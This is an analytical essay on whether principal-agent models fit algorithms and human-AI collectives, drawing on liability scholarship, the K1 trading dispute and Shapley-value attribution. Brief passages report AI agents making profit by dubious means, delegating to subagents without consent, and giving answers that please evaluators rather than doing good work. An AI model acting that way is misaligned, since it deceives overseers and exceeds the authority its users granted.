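# Principal-Agent Models and Human-Algorithm Collectives

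## The claim and where it comes from

The principal-agent model describes delegation, in which one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, and an observer can tell their acts apart. Lawyers and economists use it for employees, brokers and company directors, and many now use it for software that makes decisions for whoever runs it. Anna Beckers, a private law scholar at Maastricht University, and Gunther Teubner, a private law scholar and legal sociologist at Goethe University Frankfurt, accept the model for some uses of algorithms and reject it for others. They argue that when people and algorithms adjust to one another so closely that nobody can separate their contributions to the result, the decision belongs to the association of the two.

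### The newsroom example

*Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* (Beckers and Teubner, 2023) describes an international consortium of journalists who use software to investigate illegal tax practices. Algorithms mark, categorise and select the relevant texts from an enormous number of technical documents. The journalists work closely with the software and review its output using their own knowledge. The consortium then accuses an innocent person of misconduct, even though the software worked as its programmers intended and the journalists checked its output with due care.

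Beckers and Teubner invented the false accusation in their example and took only the setting from the Panama Papers, the records of offshore companies that newspapers reported on in 2016. An anonymous source gave about 11.5 million documents to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, according to *Big data leaks and the future of journalism* (2016), a post from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists worked through them with more than 100 media partners, according to *The Panama Papers investigation* (2019). Beckers and Teubner describe the case as real but partly amended in their main text, and as fictitious in a footnote. The footnote is right about the false accusation, since they cite no such error from the actual investigation. Even the close blend of human and machine work was still partly a prospect at the time. In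 *Automating the News*, the book they cite on hybrid journalism, Diakopoulos (2019) writes of tools that will help reporters interpret webs of banks, lawyers and shell companies in "the next Panama Papers". The example therefore explains what the thesis means but is not evidence that a failure of this kind has happened.

Beckers and Teubner also give two versions of the case. When they introduce it, the difficulty is one of proof, because nobody can clearly determine whether the algorithm or the humans were at fault. Someone may well have made a mistake, and better records might help identify who. When they return to the case near the end of the article, everyone has behaved correctly and the wrong lies only in the joint result, so better records would contain no mistake to find. A court could deal with the first version by changing the rules of evidence, for instance by asking the publisher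 to show that its staff and software worked properly. Only the second version requires a new kind of wrong, one without an individual wrongdoer.

An algorithm is a formal description of a computational procedure. Most algorithms raise none of these questions, and the argument concerns only autonomous ones. In *Digital Personhood?*, a summary of his views published on an Oxford law blog, Teubner counts software as autonomous in the legal sense when it does more than respond to a stimulus in a fixed way, pursues its own goals and makes decisions that nobody can predict. Liability is the legal duty to answer for a harm, usually by paying damages. Attribution is the social or legal practice of treating an event as the act of a particular actor. For example, when a manager signs a contract, the law treats the signature as the company's act.

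Teubner (2007), in *Rights of Non-humans?*, holds that an entity becomes an actor when others attribute events to it as its acts and attribute rights to it, whether or not it has a mind. His example is a 1522 trial in which the ecclesiastical court of Autun, in France, treated rats as actors by charging them with destroying barley crops, appointing a lawyer for them and eventually letting them win by default. This definition answers the objection that software has no consciousness. But if attribution is enough, calling something an actor only describes how people treat it, and a separate argument is needed to show that they treat it sensibly.

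### The argument in six premises

Beckers and Teubner do not number the steps of their argument. Set out in order, they are these:

1. The principal-agent model needs separable acts. It works only if an observer can tell what the principal did from what the agent did.
2. Dense interaction removes that separation. This is repeated mutual adjustment of human and algorithmic acts, so close that only an arbitrary rule could divide the result into contributions.
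3. A human-algorithm association in dense interaction makes emergent decisions. Such a decision does not match the decision of any member, or of most members, and arises from the way their contributions combine.
4. The association can count as a collective actor, a group to which others attribute decisions as its own and not only as those of its members.
5. Its risks differ in kind from those of a digital assistant, because the harm comes from the combination and not from one algorithm that its user failed to control.
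6. Individual responsibility fails, since no person (and no single algorithm) meets the conditions for answering for the harm.

They conclude that the law should attribute the wrong to the association and make the parties behind it pay, a proposal they call network liability.

Premises 2 and 3 can each hold without the other. Two authors may revise a page together until neither can say who wrote which sentence, yet both may agree with every word. Their contributions are inseparable, but the result is not emergent. A committee can reach an emergent result, one that no member wanted, even though the minutes record every vote. An emergent result is also not enough to make a collective an actor. A traffic jam arises from how drivers react to one another, but nobody considers it the jam's decision.

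Beckers and Teubner's support for premises 4 and 6 is circular, because they derive each from the other. In the abstract of *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations?* (2023), they write that models of individual accountability fail "when a human-algorithm association comes to be viewed as a collective actor". *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct* reverses the order, arguing that the wrongful act can belong only to the association because it is impossible to identify any individual actor. Each premise needs support of its own. Premise 4 would need evidence of how people and courts attribute decisions, and premise 6 would need cases in which a serious search for a responsible individual found nobody.

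### Three types of machine behaviour

Beckers and Teubner start from a classification developed outside legal scholarship, which divides studies of intelligent machines into individual, collective and hybrid ones. It comes from *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), which proposed a new field that would study these machines much as biologists study animals, by observing what they do in their environment. Computer scientists mostly test whether a machine performs its intended task. The new field would also examine how a machine's behaviour changes in other settings and how it affects the people around it.

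Studies of individual machine behaviour look at one algorithm by itself. A researcher may run the same program in different conditions, or different programs in the same condition. Researchers ask, for example, whether software that scores the risk of reoffending in parole decisions behaves unexpectedly when it meets data unlike those it was trained on. Collective machine behaviour arises among machines, such as swarms of tiny robots, the bots that edit Wikipedia, and trading programs that respond to one another before any human trader can.

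Hybrid behaviour arises between people and machines, which influence each other. People shape algorithms through design and through the data they produce, while algorithms shape what people see and choose. These influences can form a loop when people decide with an algorithm's help and their decisions then become its training data. Rahwan and colleagues report that interaction with simple bots has increased coordination among people in the laboratory, but they see an urgent need to understand such loops outside the laboratory.

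Beckers and Teubner do not derive legal rules directly from this classification, and they criticise other lawyers for drawing conclusions about liability directly from the technical properties of computers. They put what they call a socio-digital institution between the technology and the law. This is a stable set of social expectations about how algorithms behave in a given context, rather than an organisation, and it exists when people can assume that others share those expectations. The institution determines whether a program is a mere tool or an agent, so the same program may be a tool in one context and an agent in another.

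They match each type of behaviour with one institution. Individual machine behaviour belongs to digital assistance, in which an algorithm carries out a delegated task for an identifiable user. Their example is a Hong Kong investor who sued a broker after a trading computer named K1 lost him more than $20 million in one day in February 2018. Hybrid behaviour makes the human-algorithm association possible, as in a newsroom. Collective behaviour corresponds to interconnectivity, in which algorithms act on one another and society is only exposed to the effects. This happened in the 2010 "flash crash" on the US markets, when similarly programmed trading algorithms reinforced one another's moves. The risk in digital assistance is a wrong decision by an algorithm that its user could not control. In an association, the risk is a harmful decision that nobody can trace to one member, and in interconnectivity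 it is harm from algorithms acting on one another without human participation.

The classification supports less of the argument than its place at the start suggests. Rahwan and colleagues treat individual, collective and hybrid as scales of inquiry, and the same machine can be studied at all three. They discuss trading algorithms as a collective and then ask, under the hybrid heading, how such algorithms interact with human traders. Their hybrid scale also includes dating services and news filters, whose users share no common undertaking with the software. Beckers and Teubner need a further test, dense interaction, which is not part of the classification, to distinguish the newsroom from the rest of this much larger class.

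The two works differ on responsibility. Rahwan and colleagues say that studying machine behaviour does not imply that algorithms have independent agency or bear moral responsibility. They write that the owner of a dog that bites a passer-by is held responsible, and that the human stakeholders of a machine are likewise ultimately responsible for any harm its deployment causes. Beckers and Teubner can fairly answer that they borrowed a description of behaviour and take their account of responsibility from sociology and law, but then the research on machines does not support premises 4 and 6.

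Premise 3 has slightly more support. *Machine behaviour* already describes systems of many people and machines that show collective behaviour. *Human-machine social systems* (2024) develops this by treating people and machines as members of one complex system, in which network effects and nonlinear processes produce outcomes that an observer cannot necessarily deduce from individual preferences and behaviour. This makes emergence in mixed groups plausible for reasons unrelated to liability. But the newsroom example requires a decision, and an outcome that is hard to deduce from its parts may not be one.

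### How the thesis developed

The threefold division of risks predates the classification that Beckers and Teubner now base it on, and the idea of the hybrid is older than both. That idea goes back to Teubner's *Rights of Non-humans?* (2006), an article in the *Journal of Law and Society* whose argument he also presented in a lecture at the European University Institute in January 2007. The lecture combines the ideas of two sociologists, Niklas Luhmann and Bruno Latour. Luhmann held that a collective actor is a chain of communications rather than a group of people. The chain describes itself as a unit and has acts attributed to it. He reserved this status for social systems such as firms and states. Latour went further and included non-human "actants" and "hybrids" that combine humans with non-humans.

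Teubner used Latour's idea of hybrids to solve a problem in contract law. Computers were concluding contracts, but they lacked capacities, such as intention, that the law requires of a contracting party. A hybrid combines people's ability to communicate with the software's own strong influence on what they do. Teubner argued that such a hybrid develops its own preferences and interests, and that its human members act for it much as managers act for a corporation. He suggested that the law could reinterpret the principal-agent relation in electronic contracting as a hybrid relation "in its own right". At this stage, the hybrid was an alternative to the agency law that other lawyers applied to these cases.

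Twelve years after the first article, the two descriptions applied to different situations. Teubner (2018), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, distinguished the three risks and proposed a different legal status for the algorithm in each. In his Oxford summary, agency fits where algorithms act as clearly defined actors, the association where they are embedded in dense interaction with people, and a pool of risks where many algorithms are interconnected. The reason for having an association had also changed. In the lecture, software needed human partners to make up for what it lacked. Now the association was meant to spare the law from having to calculate each individual contribution, "painstakingly and often arbitrarily", as Teubner puts it. The narrower thesis is easier to defend because it doesn't cover ordinary delegation, but applying it requires deciding where dense interaction begins.

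Rahwan and colleagues published their article the following year. In their book *Three liability regimes for artificial intelligence* (2022, though they cite it as 2021), Beckers and Teubner combined its classification with the three risks. The book's abstract describes hybrids as "inseparable human-AI interactions" and locates their risk in double contingency, where each side's choices depend on the other's. Two later articles deal only with the hybrid and how far it resembles an organisation. *Mensch-Algorithmus-Hybride als Quasi-Organisationen?* (Beckers and Teubner 2022) is in German, and *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations?* followed in English in March 2023. *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, from the same year, condenses the book's whole scheme and adds the conditions under which each form of liability would apply. The most recent statement is *Digitale Aktanten,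 Hybride, Schwärme* (Beckers and Teubner 2024), a German edition of the book described in its imprint as a heavily revised and updated translation.

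## What the principal-agent model assumes

Economists study how a principal can get good work from someone whose knowledge or effort the principal cannot see, while lawyers ask when one person's act binds someone else or makes them liable. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses economic theory to describe what can go wrong in delegation, and draws on the common law of agency for principles to deal with it. Beckers and Teubner's first premise is that the model works only if an observer can tell the principal's acts from the agent's. This could be true of the economic version of the model but not the legal one, or the reverse.

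### The economic model

Before hiring, an employer (the principal) knows less about a candidate's competence than the candidate does, which economists call hidden information. After hiring, the employer may be unable to tell whether the employee (the agent) worked well, which is called hidden action. Monitoring the employee costs money, and measures of performance can mislead. Agency costs include the money spent on monitoring and the losses that occur when the agent's behaviour departs from the principal's goals.

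The linear contract model is a standard way to analyse hidden action. An owner hires a manager and sees only output, which equals the manager's effort, e, plus noise. The noise represents luck, such as a change in the market, and has mean zero and variance v. The owner pays a fixed sum, a, plus a share, b, of output. Effort costs the manager c × e²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the one before. The manager also dislikes uncertain pay, and r measures how strongly. The owner is indifferent to risk.

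Under the usual assumptions (normally distributed noise and constant risk aversion), the contract is worth this much to the manager:

a + b × e − c × e²/2 − r × b² × v/2

The manager's payoff is average pay minus the costs of effort and of bearing risk. One more unit of effort raises average pay by b and the cost of effort by c × e, so the manager maximizes this payoff by choosing e = b/c, where the two are equal. A larger share b therefore produces more effort, but it also exposes the manager to more risk.

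The owner has to make the fixed sum a just large enough for the manager to accept. Beyond that, a only moves money from one to the other, so the owner does best by choosing the b that maximises their joint gain:

e − c × e²/2 − r × b² × v/2

Putting b/c in place of e and setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives 1/c − b/c − r × b × v = 0, and therefore:

b = 1/(1 + r × c × v)

With c = 1, r = 2 and v = 0.5, the best share is 0.5. The manager supplies an effort of 0.5, and the joint gain is 0.25. If the owner could see effort, the two could agree on an effort of 1 for a fixed payment, with no risk for the manager, and the joint gain would be 0.5. Hidden effort therefore halves the joint gain. If the manager received all the output (b = 1), effort would rise to 1, but the cost of risk would reduce the joint gain to zero.

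Every step of this calculation assumes that the manager alone chooses the effort, bears its cost and can change it in response to b. The owner's work can count as part of the noise only if it does not vary with what the manager does. Suppose the owner looks at the results each day and changes the product, and the manager changes the sales pitch in response. Output then no longer equals one person's effort plus luck, and no value of b rewards the manager's effort alone. Economists call such joint work team production.

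Economists built the principal-agent model for cases in which the principal cannot observe what the agent does. It requires only that a separate effort exists, even if nobody can measure it, so an algorithm whose workings nobody understands is not a counterexample. To place a case outside the model, Beckers and Teubner would have to show that the contributions of people and algorithms are inseparable, not just hard to observe.

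### The legal doctrine

Lawyers define agency in terms of consent and control. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of American common law, agency arises when one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and subject to their control, and the other agrees to do so. The control can be incomplete. Kolt notes that, according to the Restatement, no agent is an "automaton" who executes commands perfectly.

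Authority determines which of the agent's acts count as the principal's. If a buyer's agent signs a contract within that authority, the contract binds the buyer. The agent also owes the principal duties, above all loyalty, which means acting in the principal's interest.

Vicarious liability protects outsiders by making one party liable for a wrong that another committed on its behalf. For example, an employer may be liable when its delivery driver carelessly injures a pedestrian on the job. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, distinguish it from a principal's liability for its own carelessness in choosing an agent (negligent hiring) or supervising one (negligent supervision). A principal who chose and supervised the agent carefully can still be vicariously liable if the agent did wrong within the scope of the job. Vicarious liability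 does not normally extend to independent contractors. Courts decide whether someone is a contractor by looking at the contract and how much control the principal exercised.

The economic and legal versions do not cover the same relationships. Economists treat company directors as agents of the shareholders, but under the Restatement this is not "true agency". The two versions also differ on what counts as a failure. Vicarious liability requires a wrongful act, but the manager in the linear contract does nothing wrong by supplying an effort of 0.5, since that is the manager's best choice under the contract.

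### Four assumptions

Taken together, the two versions rest on four assumptions:

- There are two parties, and an observer can identify both.
- The principal delegates the task before the agent acts.
- Each party has its own chain of action.
- When the law holds the principal liable for the agent, an observer can assign a wrongful act to the agent.

Beckers and Teubner write that a principal-agent relationship emerges when delegation creates "two autonomous but interdependent chains of action". Because the chains are interdependent, the model allows for frequent interaction. An editor and a reporter may exchange drafts all afternoon, each responding to the other's changes, but the editor still assigned the story and the reporter still wrote it. New instructions during the work also fit the model, because each can count as a further delegation. The case for an association therefore requires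 more than frequent interaction.

Liability can also sometimes be established without knowing exactly who did what. Suppose a customer can prove that one of two shop assistants carelessly caused an injury, but not which one. If the same employer is liable for both assistants' acts, it pays whichever assistant was at fault. An observer needs to distinguish between acts only where different parties would be liable for them. As a claim about law, premise 1 is therefore too strong unless Beckers and Teubner limit it to such cases.

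### The dispute over K1

Beckers and Teubner keep the principal-agent model for digital assistance. Their example is the loss caused by the trading computer K1. The investor, Li Kin-kan, met Raffaele Costa of the investment firm Tyndaris in March 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019), a news report based on court filings. The Austrian company 42.cx had developed K1 to read news and social media, estimate investors' mood and predict US stock futures. Li eventually let K1 manage $2.5 billion, made up of $250 million of his own money and credit from Citigroup.

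On the morning of 14 February 2018, K1 ordered $1.5 billion of S&P 500 futures, predicting that the index would rise. The index fell after new data showed US inflation rising faster than expected. The fall triggered a 1.4 percent stop-loss, a preset level at which the broker sells to limit losses, and the fund lost $20.5 million. The index recovered within hours, and Li's lawyers argued that the stop-loss threshold was "crude and inappropriate".

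Beckers and Teubner propose that principal-agent liability should apply under five conditions:

1. A person or organisation delegates a task to an algorithm.
2. The task requires the algorithm to make autonomous decisions.
3. The algorithm acts wrongfully in a way that a programmer could not foresee or explain.
4. Its act breaches a duty of care under a contract or under tort law, the law of civil wrongs.
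5. The claimant can prove that the act caused the damage.

When all five hold, the user alone is liable as principal. Manufacturers may still be liable for defective products, but the user chose to delegate and so bears the risk of delegation. Compensation follows the ordinary rules of contract and tort, so it extends beyond bodily injury and property damage. This would matter to Li, whose loss was purely financial.

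The condition about programmers separates these cases from ones that courts can already handle by looking at a person's state of mind. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), a law firm's commentary on the K1 dispute, compares the dispute with B2C2 v Quoine, in which a Singapore court considered an alleged mistake by a trading program. The judge found the program "largely deterministic" and therefore asked what its programmer had in mind when writing the relevant part. That method does not work when the program does something its programmer did not foresee.

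In Beckers and Teubner's analysis, a court would first ask whether Costa breached his own duties as an investment intermediary. If Li could not prove that, the court would turn to the stop-loss order, which they treat as an unlawful decision by the algorithm. Costa would be liable for it as principal, because he had promised to manage Li's portfolio and had delegated the work to K1. However, current law gives K1 no capacity to breach a duty, so they would have courts grant it partial legal capacity, just enough to perform or breach the principal's contractual obligations. They prefer this to strict liability, which they think would make Costa pay for every loss K1 caused, whether or not K1 had acted unlawfully.

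But the parties disputed who set the stop-loss. Li said Costa had told him that K1 would set it each day using its own "deep-learning capability". Costa denied this and said he had told Li that humans would set it. Daniel Mattes, the founder of 42.cx, told reporters that K1 only generated signals about market mood, and that Tyndaris decided whether and how to act on them. If Costa or Mattes was right, the stop-loss was not an autonomous decision by K1, and any carelessness lay with the people who chose the level. Li's complaint also fits the proposed rule badly. The rule applies to autonomous judgment that goes wrong, but Li's lawyers were complaining that K1 had too little judgment of its own. They argued that a computer as sophisticated as Costa had described would not have triggered the stop-loss.

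No court ruled on this question or any other issue about AI in the case, because the parties settled in May 2020, according to *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025), a survey of such cases by the law firm Collyer Bristow. Tyndaris had sued first, for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and Li's investment company, VWM, had counterclaimed for its losses, alleging that Tyndaris misrepresented what K1 could do. Beckers and Teubner, writing three years after the settlement, do not mention it. They describe the case as the first known claim for investment losses caused by an autonomous algorithm's decisions.

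The pleadings suggest a more ordinary dispute. Simmons & Simmons read them before the settlement and found that the parties disagreed about how K1 worked, how Tyndaris had described and tested it, and whether Tyndaris had used it as a prudent manager would. A court could have decided the claims by examining Tyndaris's conduct, without treating K1 as anyone's agent. Simmons & Simmons also doubted that a defendant would soon persuade a court that an AI system's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. The dispute therefore does not show that the law needs to treat algorithms as agents.

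Separating the people's decisions from the software's would also have mattered little. If the stop-loss level was set carelessly, Tyndaris would have been the natural party to hold responsible, whether its staff or K1 had set it. Beckers and Teubner name Costa as the principal, but the agreement was between Tyndaris and VWM. VWM entrusted its money to Tyndaris, which used K1. Their analysis would make Tyndaris both VWM's agent and K1's principal, so even their clearest example involves a chain of principal-agent relationships.

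### AI agents and their subagents

Legal scholars now apply the model to AI agents, which Kolt defines as systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. Kolt considers a user who tells such an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The user may know little about the agent's abilities beforehand, a problem economists call hidden information. The agent's authority is also vague, since the instruction does not specify which platforms or tactics are acceptable. Loyalty requires the agent to serve the user's interests and to ask for consent where appropriate. The agent may also pass some of the work to other agents, human or artificial, possibly without the user's agreement.

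The instruction also omits part of what the user wants. Honest dealing is harder to measure than profit, so an agent may make the profit by dubious means. Kolt relates this to the alignment problem, the difficulty of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend. Employers have a similar problem when they reward only the part of a job they can measure. Kolt draws on concepts from agency law for such problems, but does not argue that courts should apply that law directly to AI agents.

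Gabison and Xian discuss liability in more detail. In one of their examples, a radiologist asks an AI agent for a preliminary reading of a scan and suggestions for further tests. In their view, the radiologist could be liable to an injured patient for negligent selection after choosing the agent without reasonable checks, or for negligent supervision after failing to monitor it. Even a careful radiologist might be vicariously liable. Here Gabison and Xian assume that the principal has enough control over the agent for vicarious liability to apply, which a court would have to establish in each case.

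Gabison and Xian also describe systems in which the user instructs an orchestrator, an AI agent that divides the work among teams of other agents. The radiologist's orchestrator might send the scan to one agent and the patient's records to another. Gabison and Xian think a claim against the human principal is more likely to concern negligent supervision than negligent selection when an AI agent chooses the other agents. The radiologist, for example, chose only the orchestrator.

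The extension repeats the original pair, so that at every link one party delegates and another acts. A log of who gave which instruction and what each agent did would let an investigator trace a harmful result back along the chain. Gabison and Xian point out that language models may respond differently to the same instruction, or produce answers that please an evaluator at the expense of good work. This makes the agents harder to predict and supervise, but each act still belongs to a particular agent. The chain fits less well when agents debate a question until they reach a joint answer.

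### Suppliers, consent and incentives

Some objections to the model would apply even if people and algorithms never made decisions together. One is that delegation to software usually involves more than two parties. Gabison and Xian explain that companies selling AI agents mostly get the underlying models from other companies or adapt open-source ones. In the K1 dispute, NZ Herald's *So who caused the loss of Li's lamented millions?* names Tyndaris, its chief executive, and the software developer or other vendors as possible causes of the loss. It also raises the possibility that an employee should have been monitoring K1's decisions.

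Beckers and Teubner reply that each of these parties creates a different risk. Makers are responsible for programming, manufacturing and monitoring the software, and the user is responsible for delegating to it. This division is clear in principle, but a court would have to decide whether a bad result came from a defective program or from a bad autonomous decision by a sound one. It would also have to decide who the user is. Tyndaris operated K1, while VWM supplied the money and stood to profit from the trades. If K1's trading had harmed an outsider, each could have claimed that the other was the user. Gabison and Xian suggest that AI providers and their customers settle such questions by contract, once courts or legislators have clarified the basic rights and liabilities.

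Both versions of the model assume that the agent consents, but software can neither accept nor refuse an offer. Agency law requires the agent to agree, and in the linear contract the fixed sum a exists only to make the offer acceptable. The Restatement concludes that a computer program cannot be an agent in law and that programs are "at present" instruments of the people who use them. Kolt observes that the words "at present" leave room for change, and that the Restatement cites only one article in support. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who wrote a book on the law of artificial agents, suggest that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues that agency law stops being useful at the point where autonomy becomes a problem, because a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority.

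In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's error without treating the chatbot as an agent. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was an agent, servant or representative. Collyer Bristow reports that the tribunal found it remarkable to suggest that a chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay the difference in fare. Calling the chatbot an agent should not have helped the airline anyway, because a principal is vicariously liable for its agent's wrongs.

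The model's incentives are also hard to apply to software. The manager in the linear contract works harder for a larger b because the manager wants money and dislikes effort. Software has no income to gain or lose, so c and r have no obvious meaning for it. Kolt doubts that financial rewards would change how an AI agent pursues its goals, and finds it unclear how anyone could impose a fine or social disapproval on one. Monitoring may not make up for this if the agent works too fast, or on too large a scale, for people to follow. Developers do use rewards to train AI systems, but those rewards shape what the system pursues, whereas an employer offers b to someone who already has interests.

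Economists can answer the objections about consent and incentives by treating the company that supplies the software as the agent, since a company can sign a contract and lose money. In the linear contract, e then becomes the company's effort in testing its product, and the software's erratic behaviour becomes part of the noise. If that behaviour raises v from 0.5 to 2 while c and r stay at 1 and 2, the best share falls from 0.5 to 0.2. For a large or well-insured company that hardly minds risk, r is close to zero and the best share is close to 1. This approach treats the software as equipment, much as the Restatement does, whereas Beckers and Teubner want the law to treat the software itself as the agent. The economic model works without their rule for digital assistance, so that rule has to rest on law and sociology.

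Agency law adapts less easily. It can cover a chain of subagents and let suppliers share a loss by contract, but refining the doctrine cannot supply the missing consent. A court or legislature would have to grant software partial legal capacity, as Beckers and Teubner propose, or hold the company liable without calling the software an agent, as the tribunal did in Moffatt.

More elaborate economic models can also represent a stack of suppliers. Economists can write a series of contracts in which each firm is the agent of one party and the principal of the next, or let one agent serve several principals. To represent the agent that makes its profit by dubious means, they can divide an agent's effort among several tasks, some of which nobody measures. But each party in these models still chooses its own effort, so adding parties or tasks does not help when the parties' efforts cannot be separated.

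## Dense interaction: when contributions cannot be separated

Beckers and Teubner would hold an association liable only where vicarious liability fails. They also require that people and machines cooperated and reached an unlawful decision, and that their activities were "so densely intertwined" that nobody can attribute the decision to either side or establish a causal link between any individual action and the damage. The claimant must still prove that the collective decision caused the damage.

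Contributions can be inseparable in three ways, and these conditions do not distinguish between them. One is that the records are missing, as in the first version of the newsroom example. Each side still made a definite contribution, and a log of what the software flagged and what the reporters changed would have recorded it.

The combined effect of two contributions can also differ from the sum of their separate effects. A change in the software and a change in how the reporters work may each be harmless alone but produce errors together. Working out how much of the harm is due to each change requires knowing what would have happened with only one of them, which even a complete log does not record.

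In mutual adaptation, each side changes the other over time. Rahwan and colleagues describe loops in which people's decisions become training data for the software that advises them. By the time the reporters accuse someone, the software has partly shaped their judgment, and their earlier choices have partly shaped its ranking.

Mutual adaptation can occur even when the records are complete. The transcript of a chatbot conversation shows who wrote every line. Dohnány and colleagues propose that in long conversations the chatbot's tendencies and the user's cognitive biases can reinforce each other, a process they call bidirectional belief amplification. They offer this as a framework rather than an experimental finding. If they are right, a reader could not tell whose belief a line expressed from knowing who wrote it.

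### Two harmless changes

Suppose a newsroom investigates thousands of people and falsely accuses 1% of them. The supplier of its name-matching software then loosens a setting, so that the software also matches names with slightly different spellings. Around the same time, the reporters stop checking dates of birth. Either change alone would leave the rate of false accusations at 1%, because the reporters' checks would catch the wrong matches from the looser setting, and the stricter setting would pass on few wrong matches to reporters who had stopped checking. Together, the two changes raise the rate to 9%.

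Lawyers usually test causation by asking whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's conduct (the but-for test). In the newsroom, restoring either the old setting or the old habit brings the rate back to 1%. The test therefore attributes the whole 8-point rise to each change, for a total of 16 points, twice the actual rise. Adding either change alone to the original newsroom does not raise the rate, so measuring the changes that way attributes none of the rise to either.

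The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution to this kind of problem in 1953. A party's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. If the setting changes first, it adds 0 points and the habit then adds 8. If the habit changes first, it adds 0 and the setting then adds 8. Each therefore gets an average of 4 points, and the shares sum to the actual rise.

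This rule is less arbitrary than it may look. It is the only one that meets four requirements:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Parties with the same effect in every combination receive equal shares.
- A party that never affects the result receives nothing.
- When someone combines two separate problems into one, each party's shares in them simply add up.

The table compares the newsroom with two variants. The but-for column gives the sum of the two results from removing each change in turn.

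| Newsroom | Neither change | Setting only | Habit only | Both | But-for total | Shapley shares (setting, habit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both changes needed | 1% | 1% | 1% | 9% | 16 points | 4 and 4 |
| Either change enough | 1% | 9% | 9% | 9% | 0 points | 4 and 4 |
| Setting has some effect alone | 1% | 3% | 1% | 9% | 14 points | 5 and 3 |

The Shapley shares are the same whether both changes are needed to cause the problem or either is enough. The editor can solve the problem by undoing one change in the first case, but must undo both in the second.

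Some effects fail to add up only because of the scale used to measure them. Suppose each change alone raises the rate from 1% to 3%, and both together raise it to 9%. Each change alone adds 2 percentage points, but together they add 8 rather than 4. Measured as ratios, the effects are independent, because each change triples the rate and both together multiply it by 9. No change of scale would make the effects independent in the original newsroom, because there each change alone has no effect.

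The original newsroom does not meet Beckers and Teubner's condition that nobody can establish causal links between individual actions and the damage, because the but-for test identifies each change as a cause. If either change alone would have caused the damage, the test identifies neither as a cause, and the condition would hold if a court applied no other test. But courts have long made exceptions for such cases, for instance when two fires merge and burn down a house that either alone would have destroyed.

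With both changes in place, the newsroom falsely accuses 9 people in every 100 and would have accused 1 of them anyway. If the changes spared nobody who would otherwise have been accused, the chance that a given victim was accused because of the combination is 8 in 9, or about 89%. Knowing this requires all four rates, which the newsroom could estimate by running both versions of the software on old documents and giving the results to teams with different habits. The number of combinations doubles with each additional contributor, so ten contributors would require 1,024 rates.

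### Shares of causation and fault

Anyone who knows the rates can therefore always divide the result, but the shares may not reflect who was at fault. Most people would blame the newsroom if the supplier had warned it that the looser setting made checks on dates of birth essential, and the reporters ignored the warning. Most would blame the supplier if it had loosened the setting without telling anyone, after assuring the newsroom that the software checked dates of birth itself. The Shapley shares are the same in both cases because the four rates are the same.

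The shares also depend on how someone counts the parties. Suppose two teams of reporters check every name independently, and the rate rises only if both stop checking and the setting changes. Counting the reporters as one party gives the setting 4 points, while counting the teams separately gives it 8/3, or about 2.7, although the software is the same. The shares depend on the starting point too. If the loose setting had been in place for years, only the habit would have changed, and it would account for all 8 points.

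Information theory offers another way to divide a joint effect. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) applies it to human-AI teams, among other systems. The method splits what two sources reveal about an outcome into four parts. Each source has a unique part, which only that source provides. The redundant part is available from either source, and the synergistic part only from both together. Researchers can measure the information from each source alone and from both together, which gives three equations for four unknowns. They therefore have to add a rule, such as setting the redundant part equal to the smaller of the two single-source amounts. Some of the principles behind the competing rules contradict one another, and Riedl and Rosas conclude that no rule is best for every purpose.

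The original newsroom shows how much the choice matters. If the four combinations of setting and habit occur equally often, knowing both provides about 0.0247 bits of information about whether the newsroom will falsely accuse a given person, and knowing either alone provides about 0.0108 bits. The equations allow the synergistic part to be anything from 0.0031 to 0.0139 bits, or about 13% to 56% of the total.

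Beckers and Teubner are therefore right that dividing a joint effect requires a choice that the facts do not determine. But courts can often decide who was at fault without dividing the effect. When leaking gas meets a lit match, nobody can say what percentage of the explosion came from the gas. A judge instead asks who should have repaired the pipe and who should have known not to strike the match. One person may be at fault, or both, or neither, and only if neither is at fault would there be a gap for an association to fill. A later section looks for such cases in investigations of actual failures.

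### How economists treat joint output

Economists studied inseparable contributions long before anyone applied the idea to algorithms. *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, by Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz (1972), describes two men who lift heavy cargo into trucks together. No one can tell from the total weight they load in a day how much each man contributed. This is team production, which Alchian and Demsetz define by non-additivity, meaning that output is not a sum of separate amounts that each depend on one member's input.

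Since nobody can tell from the total output how hard each man worked, each is tempted to leave the lifting to the other. Alchian and Demsetz propose a monitor who watches how the men work and keeps whatever is left after paying them, which gives the monitor a reason to watch carefully. This is how they explain the owner-managed firm. They treat the firm as a set of contracts with one party in common, so their account includes joint output but no collective actor.

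Bengt Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, asked whether a team could manage without anyone observing effort. Two members choose efforts e₁ and e₂, which cost them c₁(e₁) and c₂(e₂), and together produce output x. Their joint gain is x − c₁ − c₂. It is largest when, for each member, one more unit of effort adds as much to output as it costs:

∂x/∂eᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ)

A contract pays each member an amount sᵢ(x) that depends only on output. A member who wants the largest payoff, taking the other's effort as given, chooses the effort at which:

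sᵢ′(x) × ∂x/∂eᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ)

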